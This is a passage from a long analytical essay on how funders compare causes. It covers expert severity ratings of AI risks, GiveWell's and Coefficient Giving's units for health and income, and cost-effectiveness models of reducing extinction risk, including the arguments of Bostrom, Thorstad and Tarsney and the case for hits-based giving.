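| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The order within this list means little, since the averages differ by at most 0.05 points. AI that pursues its own goals was not in the top five, although the experts gave it about a 17% chance of catastrophe, a higher chance than they gave false information. A donor who cares mainly about the worst outcomes would therefore rank the risks differently.

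The percentages are not estimates of extinction risk, because the top level covers everything from 1 million deaths to 8 billion. It also has a financial threshold of $100 billion in damage, which one very expensive hurricane can reach. At $10 million per statistical life, 1 million deaths would be 100 times as costly as that. Saeri and colleagues add that their participants were not proven forecasters and may have been unusually worried about AI, especially as they rated only risks within their own expertise.

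MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that risks this large require substantial mitigations. That may well be right, but a funder can't choose between mitigations from a severity ranking alone. The survey didn't cover each risk's tractability, the cost of reducing it, or current spending. Suppose $1 billion would cut a 20% risk by 1 percentage point, while $100 million would do the same for a 10% risk. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, spending on the smaller risk does ten times as much good per dollar.

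The second scenario comes closest to filling this gap. Under it, the experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competition fell by more than half, a larger proportional drop than for weapons or dangerous capabilities. But the scenario described an unspecified effort by all governments and organizations, and the experts may have imagined quite different policies, so the result is very weak evidence about the effect of one more grant.

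### Authority and scope

NICE, finance ministries and research agencies have a legal mandate to spend public money or advise on it, and they follow published procedures. A drug company can appeal against an unfavourable NICE decision if it thinks the process was unfair or the decision was unreasonable given the evidence, and NICE will consider a new appraisal if significant new evidence appears. US regulators have to invite public comment, and opponents can challenge the resulting rules in court. Philanthropists who rank causes have no comparable mandate, and people working in a field that scores badly have nobody to appeal to. Publishing the estimates lets outsiders find mistakes, as GiveWell did with estimates for deworming, but doesn't oblige anyone to correct them.

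A mandate also limits what an institution compares. The British Treasury has valued a healthy year at £70,000 when appraising public projects, more than twice what NICE usually pays for one. The two figures measure different things. *The value of health and well-being from a societal perspective* explains that a threshold can represent either the health care that new spending displaces or what society is willing to pay for health. But a road scheme that barely passes at £70,000 buys less than half as much health per pound as a drug that barely passes at £30,000, and no official has the job of moving money between them.

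The gaps are much wider across borders. GiveWell's 2022 figure for bed nets works out at about $170 per DALY, roughly 1/200 of the bottom of NICE's new range, but the NHS exists to treat patients in Britain. Cost-benefit analysis accounts for future generations mostly through a discount rate and rarely includes animals. Saeri and colleagues included the welfare of AI systems in their list of risks, but the experts struggled to rate it on a scale written for harms to people, so the paper's main results exclude those ratings.

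## Can lives saved now and extinction risk be measured in one unit?

A funder that supports malaria nets, vaccine research and housing policy can easily pay much more for a healthy year in one program than in another, as the British government does. Coefficient Giving tries to prevent this in its global health and wellbeing work by valuing every grant in one unit, the $CG. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* defines one $CG as the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A grant that does that much good per dollar scores 1x.

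### A dollar to someone earning $50,000

The unit relies on a logarithmic model of income, in which equal percentage gains are worth the same to everyone. Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, gives the formula:

value in $CG = 50,000 × ln((base income + gain) ÷ base income).

An extra $1 for someone who earns $500 a year raises their income by 0.2% and is worth about $CG 100, the same as an extra $100 for someone who earns $50,000. Doubling anyone's income for a year is worth 50,000 × ln 2, or about $CG 35,000.

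A healthy year counts as $CG 100,000, roughly the value of doubling one person's income for three years. At a funding bar of 1,000x, each dollar has to produce $CG 1,000, so the funder will pay up to $100 for a healthy year. The same bar applies to grants that don't save lives. In *Giving Tuesday*, Zvi (2026) quotes Coefficient's Dylan Matthews on the Jones Act, a US law that restricts shipping between American ports. Matthews calculates that the bar would justify spending $1.7 million for a 1% chance of repealing the law ten years early.

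The $100,000 figure is a judgement. Most studies find that people would give up six months' to ten years' income for another healthy year, which is $25,000 to $500,000 at the reference income. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, originally used $50,000. It doubled this after reviewing surveys, data on life satisfaction and the values other organizations use. It preferred an obviously round number because any exact choice seemed fairly arbitrary. The last column shows how the change altered the meaning of the bar.

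| Period | Bar | Value of a healthy year | Most the funder would pay for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2019 | 100x | $50,000 | $500 |
| From 2019 | 1,000x | $50,000 | $50 |
| After the change in health's value | 1,000x | $100,000 | $100 |
| From 2023 | 2,100x | $100,000 | $48 |
| December 2025 | 2,000x | $100,000 | $50 |
| July 2026 | 1,000x | $100,000 | $100 |

The latest cut came from a change in the budget, and the funder still values health the same way. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that the funder expects much more philanthropic money in future, so it wants to save lives now, while that is cheaper, and give charities time to grow. It also thinks advanced AI could make the world so rich that aid is needed less later. Much of the expected money depends on volatile assets, and the funder accepts that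 it may never arrive.

### GiveWell's unit

GiveWell sets the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year at 1 unit. Its benchmark is the good done by giving cash to someone who lives on $2.15 a day, at 2017 prices adjusted for local purchasing power. GiveWell puts this at about 0.003 units per dollar, so one doubling costs roughly $330. Until November 2025 the benchmark was GiveDirectly's main cash program. New research then suggested that the program was three to four times as good as GiveWell had thought, so GiveWell separated the benchmark from the program to keep the unit the same.

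GiveWell assigns the other outcomes moral weights, which are their values relative to that doubling. GiveWell (2025) gives 134 units to preventing the death of a five-year-old, 86 for a forty-year-old, 84 for a newborn, and 2.3 for preventing a year's worth of ill health. GiveWell's bar has been 6x since May 2026, or about 0.018 units per dollar. A program whose only effect was saving five-year-olds would therefore pass if it cost less than about $7,400 per life.

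These weights have changed a great deal since early 2019, when GiveWell combined the personal values of its staff and got 48 for a child and 85 for an adult. It then paid the research group IDinsight to survey about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. Respondents placed more value on saving lives relative to raising incomes than the staff did, and they put young children well ahead of adults. GiveWell moved both weights to 100, then adjusted them by age after consulting about 70 of its largest donors. The weight for a five-year-old is now nearly three times what the staff gave a child, so life-saving programs look much better compared with cash transfers, even without new evidence about what the programs achieve.

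The survey also shows how hard it is to get an exchange rate by asking people. According to GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*, about 38% of respondents chose preventing child deaths over any amount of extra consumption they were offered, up to $10 million. Their answers don't yield a rate, and GiveWell's weights depend heavily on how it counts them. GiveWell calls its current approach unsatisfactory and plans to revisit it.

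### Converting one health unit into another

In December 2025, Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) equated 9x in GiveWell's unit with about 2,000x in its own. The published figures allow a rough check:

1. At 9x, a dollar buys 0.027 doublings of consumption. At $CG 35,000 each, that is about 940x.
2. Coefficient values a healthy year at 2.9 doublings and GiveWell at 2.3, so Coefficient gives health about 25% more weight. It estimates that 77% of the benefits of GiveWell's grants come through health, which raises the figure to about 1,100x.
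3. Coefficient multiplies by a "fudge factor" of 1.6, because its models tend to make the same grant look better than GiveWell's do. The result is about 1,800x, and rounding in GiveWell's 0.003 could explain the remaining gap.

The third step matters most and has the least support. GiveWell and Coefficient each assessed a sample of the other's grants in 2022 and did so again with new grants in 2025. In 2025, Coefficient's estimates for GiveWell's grants were 1.11 times as high as GiveWell's. GiveWell discounts more for weak evidence, but it also counts benefits that Coefficient leaves out, such as the higher incomes that follow from better health, and these differences nearly cancel. For Coefficient's own grants, many of which fund policy work and research, Coefficient's estimates were about 3 times as high as GiveWell's, up from 1.27 times in 2022. The two exercises involved different researchers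 and different grants, so nobody could say exactly why the gap had grown. GiveWell may doubt assumptions about how often policy campaigns succeed and how long their effects last.

Coefficient gave equal weight to both teams' views and raised the factor from 1.18 to 1.6. This and a higher estimate of health's share made GiveWell's grants look 44% better. With a factor of 1.11, 9x would have been about 1,400x, well below Coefficient's bar at the time. With a factor of 3, it would have been about 3,750x, and Coefficient would have had reason to move money out of its own programs.

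By the same conversion, Coefficient's new 1,000x bar is about 4.5x on GiveWell's scale. GiveWell had lowered its own bar only from 8x to 6x, and expected the change to allow around $90 million in extra grants that year (*Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). On these figures, GiveWell's last dollar still does about a third more good than Coefficient's, which is a reason to send GiveWell more money. Reid announced an increase in November in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026), though he attributes it mainly to the funders' wish to spend faster.

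Even counting the years lost to one death requires a choice. Open Philanthropy found that a young child's death from malaria in Kenya counts as 51 lost healthy years under GiveWell's weights, 68 under national life tables, and more than 84 under the Global Burden of Disease study. All these disagreements are between people who measure health and income, mostly in the same countries and often from the same data.

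### From healthy years to extinction

80,000 Hours attempts the wider conversion in its rubric for scale. A problem scores 14 if solving it would do as much good as any of these:

- cutting the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point, or raising the expected value of the future by 1%
- adding $100 trillion a year to world output, spread proportionally
- adding $3 trillion to the incomes of the poorest 2 billion people
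- saving 1 billion healthy years each year.

About 8 billion people are alive, and if they have 40 years left on average, extinction now would cost them 320 billion years of life. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would therefore save them 3.2 billion years in expectation, or fewer if the catastrophe were 20 years away. If the billion healthy years in 80,000 Hours' rubric is a single gain, the rubric values that reduction at less than a third of what it is worth to people already alive, and gives no value to the lives of anyone born later. 80,000 Hours is very unlikely to mean this, because it takes a longtermist perspective.

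The words "each year" suggest a continuing gain, but the rubric doesn't specify how long it continues. After about three years, the health gain equals what living people would lose from a 1% chance of extinction. After 50 years, it reaches 50 billion healthy years, about 16 times that loss. Coefficient's method avoids this ambiguity by multiplying yearly benefits by a stated number of years. Hickman gives its default as five, on the assumption that someone else would eventually have achieved the same thing. Over five years, the health gain would be 5 billion healthy years.

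The choice can affect a ranking. A 10% risk of extinction from AI scores 16, and 80,000 Hours lists curing cancer, worth 100 million healthy years each year, at 12. That four-point gap is just enough for 80,000 Hours to be reasonably confident in the order. If a donor counts only people alive today and credits the cancer cure with 50 years of benefits, removing the AI risk is worth 32 billion healthy years and curing cancer 5 billion. The gap then shrinks to 1.6 points, which 80,000 Hours would treat as a close call.

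### What the rate depends on

The estimated loss from extinction depends most on how many future people count. *Population ethics* is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist. On a *total view*, an extra happy life makes the world better, so the loss includes the value of every life that would have followed. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and people who never exist lose nothing, so the loss is close to the 320 billion years above.

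The table shows how far apart these views are. For each view, it gives how much a $1 million grant would have to reduce the risk of extinction to match health grants at $100 per healthy year, assuming a constant population of 8 billion in good health.

| Whose years count | Years lost to extinction | Cut in risk needed from $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 320 billion | 1 in 32 million |
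| Everyone, forever, discounted at 1.5% a year | 530 billion | 1 in 53 million |
| Everyone for 1,000 years | 8 trillion | 1 in 800 million |
| Everyone for 1 million years | 8,000 trillion | 1 in 800 billion |
| Everyone for 100 million years | 800,000 trillion | 1 in 80 trillion |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 2.5 million, or nearly 13 points on the rubric. The second row uses the British Treasury's discount rate for health, which removes almost all the value of the distant future. The rubric's own rate, if read as 50 years of health gains, makes humanity's future worth about 600 years at today's population. That is very low for a longtermist, unless better health now also improves the distant future. 80,000 Hours hopes its measures track long-run effects, so it may be assuming this, but it hasn't fully explained its reasoning.

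Population ethics also affects the value of saving lives now, because a child who survives may later have children. Open Philanthropy had not settled on a view about this when it set its value for a year of healthy life.

Animals raise a similar difficulty. At past costs, $1 million spares about 12 million hens from cages, while at Coefficient's bar it buys 10,000 healthy human years. Helping the hens is the better use of the money if sparing one from a cage is worth more than about 1/1,200 of a healthy human year, or seven hours of healthy life. No trial can establish whether it is. Animals also affect the value of preventing extinction. 80,000 Hours estimates that factory farming affects around a trillion animals a year, and someone who gives their suffering great weight and expects it to continue will value humanity's survival less.

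The rate also depends on what counts as a benefit. Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) used wellbeing-adjusted life years (WELLBYs), which are based on how people rate their own lives, to estimate the value of doubling consumption and of preventing a young child's death. One survey-based chart that Open Philanthropy examined suggests that a very poor person's income would have to rise 64-fold to double their reported life satisfaction. Taken literally, that makes a healthy year worth about $CG 200,000, twice the current figure. Valuing survival in WELLBYs also requires choosing the score at which life is no better than not existing. If people rate their lives at 5 out of 10, a year is worth 5 points when that score is 0 and 3 points when it is 2.

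### A fixed rate, separate units or a range

A fixed rate lets an organization put every problem on one list and lets critics see the number they disagree with. This works reasonably well within global health, where surveys and studies limit the plausible values, but much less well for extinction. 80,000 Hours considers its rubric most robust when both problems use the same measure, and says its choice of measures is not fully up to date with its latest thinking. According to 80,000 Hours' *Yardsticks*, a good measure is both relevant and easy to observe. Healthy years are easier to observe than extinction risk but less relevant to a longtermist, so choosing either measure gives up one of these qualities.

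Coefficient uses one unit, $CG, for human health and income but not for farm animals or the far future. Instead, it divides its budget among worldviews. GiveWell did something similar in 2008, when it hoped to find the best programs under several definitions of value and leave the major judgements to donors. Keeping separate units avoids false precision, but the budget still implies an exchange rate. Suppose the last $1 million spent on health buys 10,000 healthy years and the last $1 million spent on AI cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million. A funder who is content with that split is implicitly treating extinction as a loss of 1 trillion healthy years.

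Donors can use a range of rates to see which decisions depend on their values. If a $1 million grant cuts the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 32 million, it beats the health bar even when only living people count, so donors who disagree about future generations can still agree to fund it. If it cuts the risk by 1 in 800 million, it beats the bar only for donors who give substantial weight to people born centuries from now. The range is too wide to produce a single ranking, but a grantmaker can use it to decide how large an effect to look for.

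## What do cost-effectiveness models say about reducing AI risk?

The simplest cost-effectiveness model of AI risk counts only the 8 billion people alive today. If $1 billion of safety work lowers the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, it saves 8 billion × 0.0001 = 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. A charity that saves a child's life for $3,000, the figure Todd uses, would save about 333,000 children with the same money. The safety work would match that if it lowered the risk by about 0.004 percentage points, or one chance in 24,000.

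Counting years of life instead of lives reduces the safety work's advantage a little, because a child has more years left than the average person. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* assumes a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so people would lose an average of 32.5 years each if extinction happened tomorrow. At $1,250 a life, the safety work costs about $38 per year of life saved. Under GiveWell's weights, a child who dies of malaria loses 51 healthy years, so the charity spends about $59 per year saved. The safety work's advantage therefore falls from a factor of 2.4 to about 1.5, and it falls further if the catastrophe is decades away, since many people alive now will have died of something else by then.

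### The assumed effect

No trial has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of extinction, so the 0.01-point reduction is an assumption, and the cost per life depends heavily on it.

| Cut in extinction risk from $1 billion | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 8 million | $125 |
| 0.01 points | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.001 points | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.0001 points | 8,000 | $125,000 |

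80,000 Hours' estimates suggest where AI safety might fall in this table. If the risk is 10% and doubling the field's effort would remove 1% of that risk, the doubling would lower it by 0.1 percentage points. For a field that spends $1.5 billion a year, ten years of doubled effort would cost an extra $15 billion, or $1,875 per life saved, which is less than the charity's cost. If the risk is only 1%, the cost per life rises to $18,750, far more than the charity's. If the risk is 10% but a doubling removes 5% of it, the cost falls to $375. Models of problem difficulty and expert forecasts are too imprecise to rule out any of these cases.

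### What governments should pay

Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) contains one of the earliest published models. He estimated that a $20 billion system to detect and deflect asteroids would cost $2.50 per year of life saved. This assumes that the system would halve a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, and that a population of 10 billion would otherwise last another 1.6 million years. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, the system would save 4,000 lives in expectation, at $5 million each. Rich governments pay that much to save a life through road safety, but it is over 1,600 times what Todd's charity needs, so the asteroid system can compete with global health only if future generations count.

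Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the US government should spend far more on catastrophic risk even if future generations don't matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war gives at least a 17% chance of such a catastrophe within a century, or about 1.85% per decade. They propose a package of measures, including vaccine development, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research, that would cost under $400 billion over ten years. They assume the package would lower the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

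With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5 in 9. The package would therefore save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount this at 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if it includes only the benefits to them.

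They support the 0.1 points by imagining a huge set of worlds that fit our evidence about this one. They claim the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of those worlds. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is more likely. At 0.5 points, with a standard value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs. But the package fails their conservative test if the true effect is below about 0.06 points.

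Worldwide, a cut of 0.1 points saves 5 million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. That is good value for a government that values each citizen's life at millions of dollars, but not for a donor who can save a child's life through a charity for $3,000. The AI part of the package may do better, since it accounts for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion itemized cost. To match the charity, it would have to produce about two-thirds of the 0.1-point cut by itself.

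Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund projects that barely help people alive today, such as refuges where survivors could begin to rebuild civilization, up to the amount citizens are willing to pay out of concern for the future. They oppose giving the distant future its full longtermist weight, because that would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject it. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, that would raise $1.65 billion a year.

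### Jones on AI

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI alone. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. That could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year for 20 years, depending on how well the spending works.

Jones's full model adds an estimate of how well spending reduces the risk. In the baseline case, there is a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones calculates that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year if future generations are given no weight. This falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. Across a range of simulations, the average is over 8%.

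These results look too high on Jones's own figures, at least in the March 2025 version. He values removing all of the removable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP. The calculation seems to weigh the value of life against one year's spending instead of ten. When all ten years are counted, the first dollar spent in the baseline case buys only about 42 cents of benefit, so the best level of spending is zero.

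That doesn't refute the case for spending, because the baseline rests on a very pessimistic assumption about how much money can reduce the risk. American GDP is about $29 trillion, so the baseline implies that the first $1 billion lowers the risk by roughly 0.00001 percentage points, about a thousandth of the effect in the simple model. If spending were ten times as effective as the baseline assumes, the best level would be about 2% of GDP a year. Jones's broader conclusion, that at least 1% is usually justified, could therefore still be right. Gilson (2026) reports in an article for Stanford's business school that Jones has said he can't give an exact number.

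*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) leaves out how effective safety spending is. It compares a future with risky AI to one where society gives up a share of its consumption every year, forever, and is certain to avoid disaster. In this model, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption even at the low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The paper concludes that underinvestment in safety is "colossal". But no real spending guarantees safety, and a willingness to pay 10% for a guarantee is little help in deciding whether to pay for research that might remove a thousandth of the risk. The model discounts the future at 3% a year, so people living many centuries from now hardly affect its result.

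### One model for every cause

These models assess only catastrophic risk, but Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, built a tool that also covers global health and animal welfare. Users enter a range of values for each uncertain input, and the software samples from those ranges many times to produce a spread of possible results. Much of the expected value comes from unlikely combinations of extreme inputs, even for fairly simple short-term projects. In one early run, campaigns for chickens had a higher expected value than work on misaligned AI, but the inputs for existential risk were little more than placeholders.

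In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a fund that divides donations among causes using a newer model. For each charitable fund it covers, the model estimates the effects in six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, under eight attitudes to risk. It then multiplies the effect in each period by that period's weight under a given worldview and adds up the results.

Whether work on AI risk is merely competitive with other causes or far ahead of them depends mainly on effects more than 500 years from now. Suppose a fund that works on catastrophic risk does 1 unit of good over the next 500 years and 1 million units after that. A donor who puts no weight on the later period would give the fund a score of 1, while a donor who gives that period a weight of just 0.001 would give it 1,001. Rethink Priorities confirmed in a reply to a reader that any weight meaningfully above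 zero has this kind of effect. It limits the effect on its recommendations by combining 14 worldviews, some of which put no weight on the far future.

### The size of the future

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) gives the classic argument for counting that period. Suppose Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives for 100 years. The future then contains 10¹⁶ lives, and lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million of them. The numbers are far larger if humanity settles space or creates minds that run on computers. Bostrom gives his estimate for that future only a 1% chance of being correct, but still calculates that lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as saving a billion lives.

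On the Earth-bound estimate, the $1 billion in the simple model would save a trillion lives at a tenth of a cent each. That cost is so low that a health charity would save fewer lives per dollar even after correcting for any plausible error in the assumed effect.

David Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* replies that preventing extinction this century doesn't secure a billion years. Humanity still has to survive the next century, and the one after that. His basic model makes the point with a little algebra. Let v be the value of one century of human life and r the chance of extinction in each century, and suppose a century counts only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is

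v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If humanity does survive this century, it gets v for the century itself and can still expect v(1 − r)/r from later ones. Together these come to v/r. Now suppose some safety work removes a fraction f of this century's risk. The chance of survival rises by f × r, so the gain is

f × r × v/r = f × v.

The risk r cancels out because a higher r means there is more risk to remove, but also that humanity will probably not last long afterwards. Removing a tenth of this century's risk gains a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 1% or 50%, and removing all of it gains one century.

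If the population stays at 8 billion and the risk of extinction is 10% per century, a humanity that survives this century can expect 8 trillion years of life, including the century itself. People alive today would lose 260 billion years to extinction, or 32.5 years each, so counting future generations makes safety work about 31 times as valuable. Bostrom's argument would make it millions of times as valuable.

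More generous assumptions raise the gain only somewhat. At 10% risk per century, the gain is 10 × f × v if successive centuries are worth v, 2v, 3v and so on, and 190 × f × v if they are worth v, 4v, 9v and so on. Research that lowered the risk by a tenth in every century would gain 1.1 centuries, compared with 0.1 if it lowered the risk only in this century.

### Would the risk fall and stay low?

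Reducing the risk has astronomical value only if we are in a *time of perils*, a dangerous period after which the risk falls to a very low level and stays there. If the risk is r this century and s in every later one, surviving this century is worth v/s, and the gain becomes f × v × r/s. The table shows the gain, in multiples of f × v, when the risk is 10% per century until the dangerous period ends.

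| Risk per century afterwards | Danger ends after this century | After 10 centuries | After 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no fall) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 10 | 4.5 | 1.05 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 39 | 1.6 |
| 1 in a million | 100,000 | 39,000 | 570 |

For surviving this century to be very valuable, the risk has to fall soon and by a large amount. If the danger lasts for 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly die out before reaching safety, so surviving this century is much less valuable.

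The most direct argument for an early fall in existential risk is based on AI. If people build very capable systems that do what their developers intend, those systems could help prevent pandemics and wars, and the danger from building them would be largely over. If people fail, humanity may not survive to face later risks. On this view, the risk is concentrated in the transition to advanced AI. But the same systems would speed up the invention of new weapons, and someone would have to keep the systems under good control for thousands of centuries.

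Another argument is economic. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that humanity is now advanced enough to face high risks but not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on reducing them. Richer people have more to lose and can pay more for safety, so faster growth might shorten the dangerous period. Thorstad objects that this kind of model ties the danger to consumption, when the worst risks come from particular technologies that a rich society can also invent. A third hope is that settlements on other planets would survive a disaster on Earth. They would help against asteroids and nuclear winter, but much less against hostile AI, which could follow people there.

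How low the risk could plausibly go depends partly on natural hazards. Ord puts the risk from all natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If every human-made danger vanished after this century and natural risk stayed the same, the multiple would be 1,000. To reach the bottom row of the table, humanity would also have to protect itself against nearly all natural disasters.

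A substantial fall in risk after the arrival of advanced AI seems possible, but there is little evidence for a permanent fall to one in a million. Even a 1% chance of that outcome right after this century, though, adds about 1,000 to the expected multiple. The expected value could therefore still be very large despite Thorstad's argument, but the argument shows that almost all of this value comes from a scenario nobody can check. Many people distrust very large estimates built that way.

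### How influence decays

Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) models how long the effect of a present action lasts. Suppose a grant saves humanity from extinction. Later events could still erase the difference it made. Humanity could die out for another reason, or, if it had gone extinct without the grant, another intelligent species might eventually have taken its place. If such events happen at a constant rate of q per year, the grant has a probability of e^(−qt) of still making a difference after t years, and its effect lasts 1/q years on average.

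If humanity stays on Earth at about its present size, the benefit is the yearly value of civilization divided by q. If q is 0.1% a year, the effect lasts 1,000 years on average, so a $1 million grant has to lower the risk by 1 in 800 million to match Coefficient's health grants. If q is 1% a year, the grant has to lower the risk by 1 in 80 million.

In Tarsney's other model, civilization spreads through space in every direction, so the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time and the total benefit is roughly proportional to 1/q⁴. If q is ten times smaller, survival is 10,000 times as valuable. A 1% chance that q is a tenth of the best estimate therefore contributes about 100 times as much expected value as the best estimate.

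Tarsney concludes that longtermist projects are probably the better choice if the aim is simply to maximize expected value, but that on some reasonable views about the world, this is only because of minuscule chances of astronomical payoffs. He agrees with Thorstad about where the value comes from, but is more favorable to longtermism overall. The practical lesson for donors is that adding a few centuries to the simple model changes the required effect by a factor of 10 or 100. Any larger change depends on space settlement or near-permanent safety.

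### What carries over from global health

The arithmetic used for bed nets works just as well for AI risk. A donor can write down the assumed effect, the number of people affected and the cost, calculate the cost per life saved, and see which input, if changed, would reverse the decision. Other people can then check the estimate for mistakes.

Researchers can test malaria nets by giving them to some villages first and comparing deaths with those in villages still waiting, but they can't run a similar trial on AI catastrophe because there is only one world to observe. They can test narrower questions with experiments on AI models, but someone then has to judge how much a good result lowers the chance of catastrophe.

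The starting level of risk is also much less certain for AI than for malaria or asteroids. Health agencies count or estimate malaria deaths each year, and astronomers can estimate asteroid risk from craters and surveys of the sky. Newberry's *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects* builds on Matheny's work by sorting objects by diameter, which is a good guide to how much damage they would do. For AI, Shulman and Thornley had to rely on opinion: Ord's 10% over a century, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10% before 2070, and a median of 5% in a survey of machine-learning researchers.

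Feedback is the hardest part of GiveWell's approach to replace. GiveWell can check whether people are using their bed nets and revise its estimate. If AI causes no catastrophe, a donor won't learn whether a grant helped, because the world would most likely survive whether the risk was 10% or 9.99%. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked for public estimates, even rough ones, of what AI safety charities achieve. He knew of one regular review of these charities, but it had no concrete measures of impact and had stopped in 2021. As an example, he suggested that $10 million to a charity might reduce extinction risk by 0.01% to 0.1%. If he meant percentage points, that is $1.25 to $12.50 per life, or 100 to 1,000 times cheaper than in the simple model, and a donor couldn't learn from later events which estimate was closer to the truth.

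## When is a small chance of a large success worth funding?

A funder who may never learn whether a grant worked can still weigh its odds in advance. In a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky compared two hypothetical $1 million grants. One was certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, while the other had a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Their expected value is the same, so a funder who maximizes expected value has no reason to prefer either. Karnofsky also suspected that much of the best philanthropy is a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes do most of the good and make up for many failures. *Hits-based giving* means choosing grants on that assumption.

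Karnofsky's main evidence was historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, which, according to Wikipedia, his source, saved over a billion people from starvation. The philanthropist Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of the crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky added that philanthropists can support ideas that governments and companies can't, because they answer to neither voters nor shareholders. He also noted that venture capitalists already invest in projects with a small chance of a large success.

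The Green Revolution supports his case even if the foundation deserves credit for only 1% of a billion lives saved. That is 10 million lives, which would cost $30 billion to save at Todd's figure of $3,000 each. A funder could spend most of that sum on failed projects and still save more lives per dollar than the charity.

### Ten grants and one success

At a 2017 Open Philanthropy event, Karnofsky imagined ten big bets, nine of which fail "miserably and even comically". If ten $1 million grants each have a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, together they prevent 5,000 deaths in expectation, the same as ten grants that were each certain to prevent 500. But there is a 35% chance that none succeeds, a 39% chance that exactly one does, and a 26% chance that two or more do. A larger portfolio of such grants is less likely to fail completely.

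| Chance that each grant succeeds | No success in 5 grants | No success in 10 | No success in 50 | Grants needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 4% | 82% | 66% | 13% | 74 |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 61% | 299 |

The 4% row comes from *Donors are holding AI wealth at enormous risk* (Lewars, 2026), which reports that about 4% of venture financings return more than ten times the money invested and about two-thirds lose money. Lewars advises large donors, and says that many who claim a high tolerance for risk made fewer than ten grants in the past year. He recommends that they give through pooled funds, and discloses that he runs one.

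A reader asked why a donor shouldn't give everything to the single best opportunity. On Karnofsky's premises that would be fine, because spreading the money makes total failure less likely without raising the expected number of lives saved. But donors have other reasons to spread it. A single project eventually runs out of good uses for more money, and Lewars thinks most donors would quit after a year of taking such risks.

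The table also assumes that the grants succeed or fail independently. AI safety grants share several assumptions, for example that AI companies will act on outside research. If they don't, many of the grants will fail together, however large the portfolio.

### Trusting the grantmaker

In his essay, Karnofsky rejects several rules that GiveWell's readers might have expected him to follow. He doesn't require strong evidence, because gathering it takes long, well-funded work, and ideas backed by such evidence have usually attracted other funders already. He is willing to side with some experts against others, though he would worry if no experienced person agreed with him. He accepts controversy, and doesn't expect staff to justify every grant fully in writing, because causes that are easy to explain to outsiders tend to be popular already.

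The funder relies on a trusted specialist instead. Karnofsky thought large committees make defensible decisions but rarely outstanding ones. The specialist looks for strong leaders, gives them money with few conditions, and considers how much good the best plausible outcome would do and how much damage the worst could do. Managers question the specialist about the weakest parts of a proposal, and check less and less over the years.

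Karnofsky also refused to exclude friends from advising him or seeking grants, since they included the people whose judgement he valued most. He promised to disclose such connections to decision-makers and to look for the best counterarguments. He ruled out deception and coercion, however promising the project.

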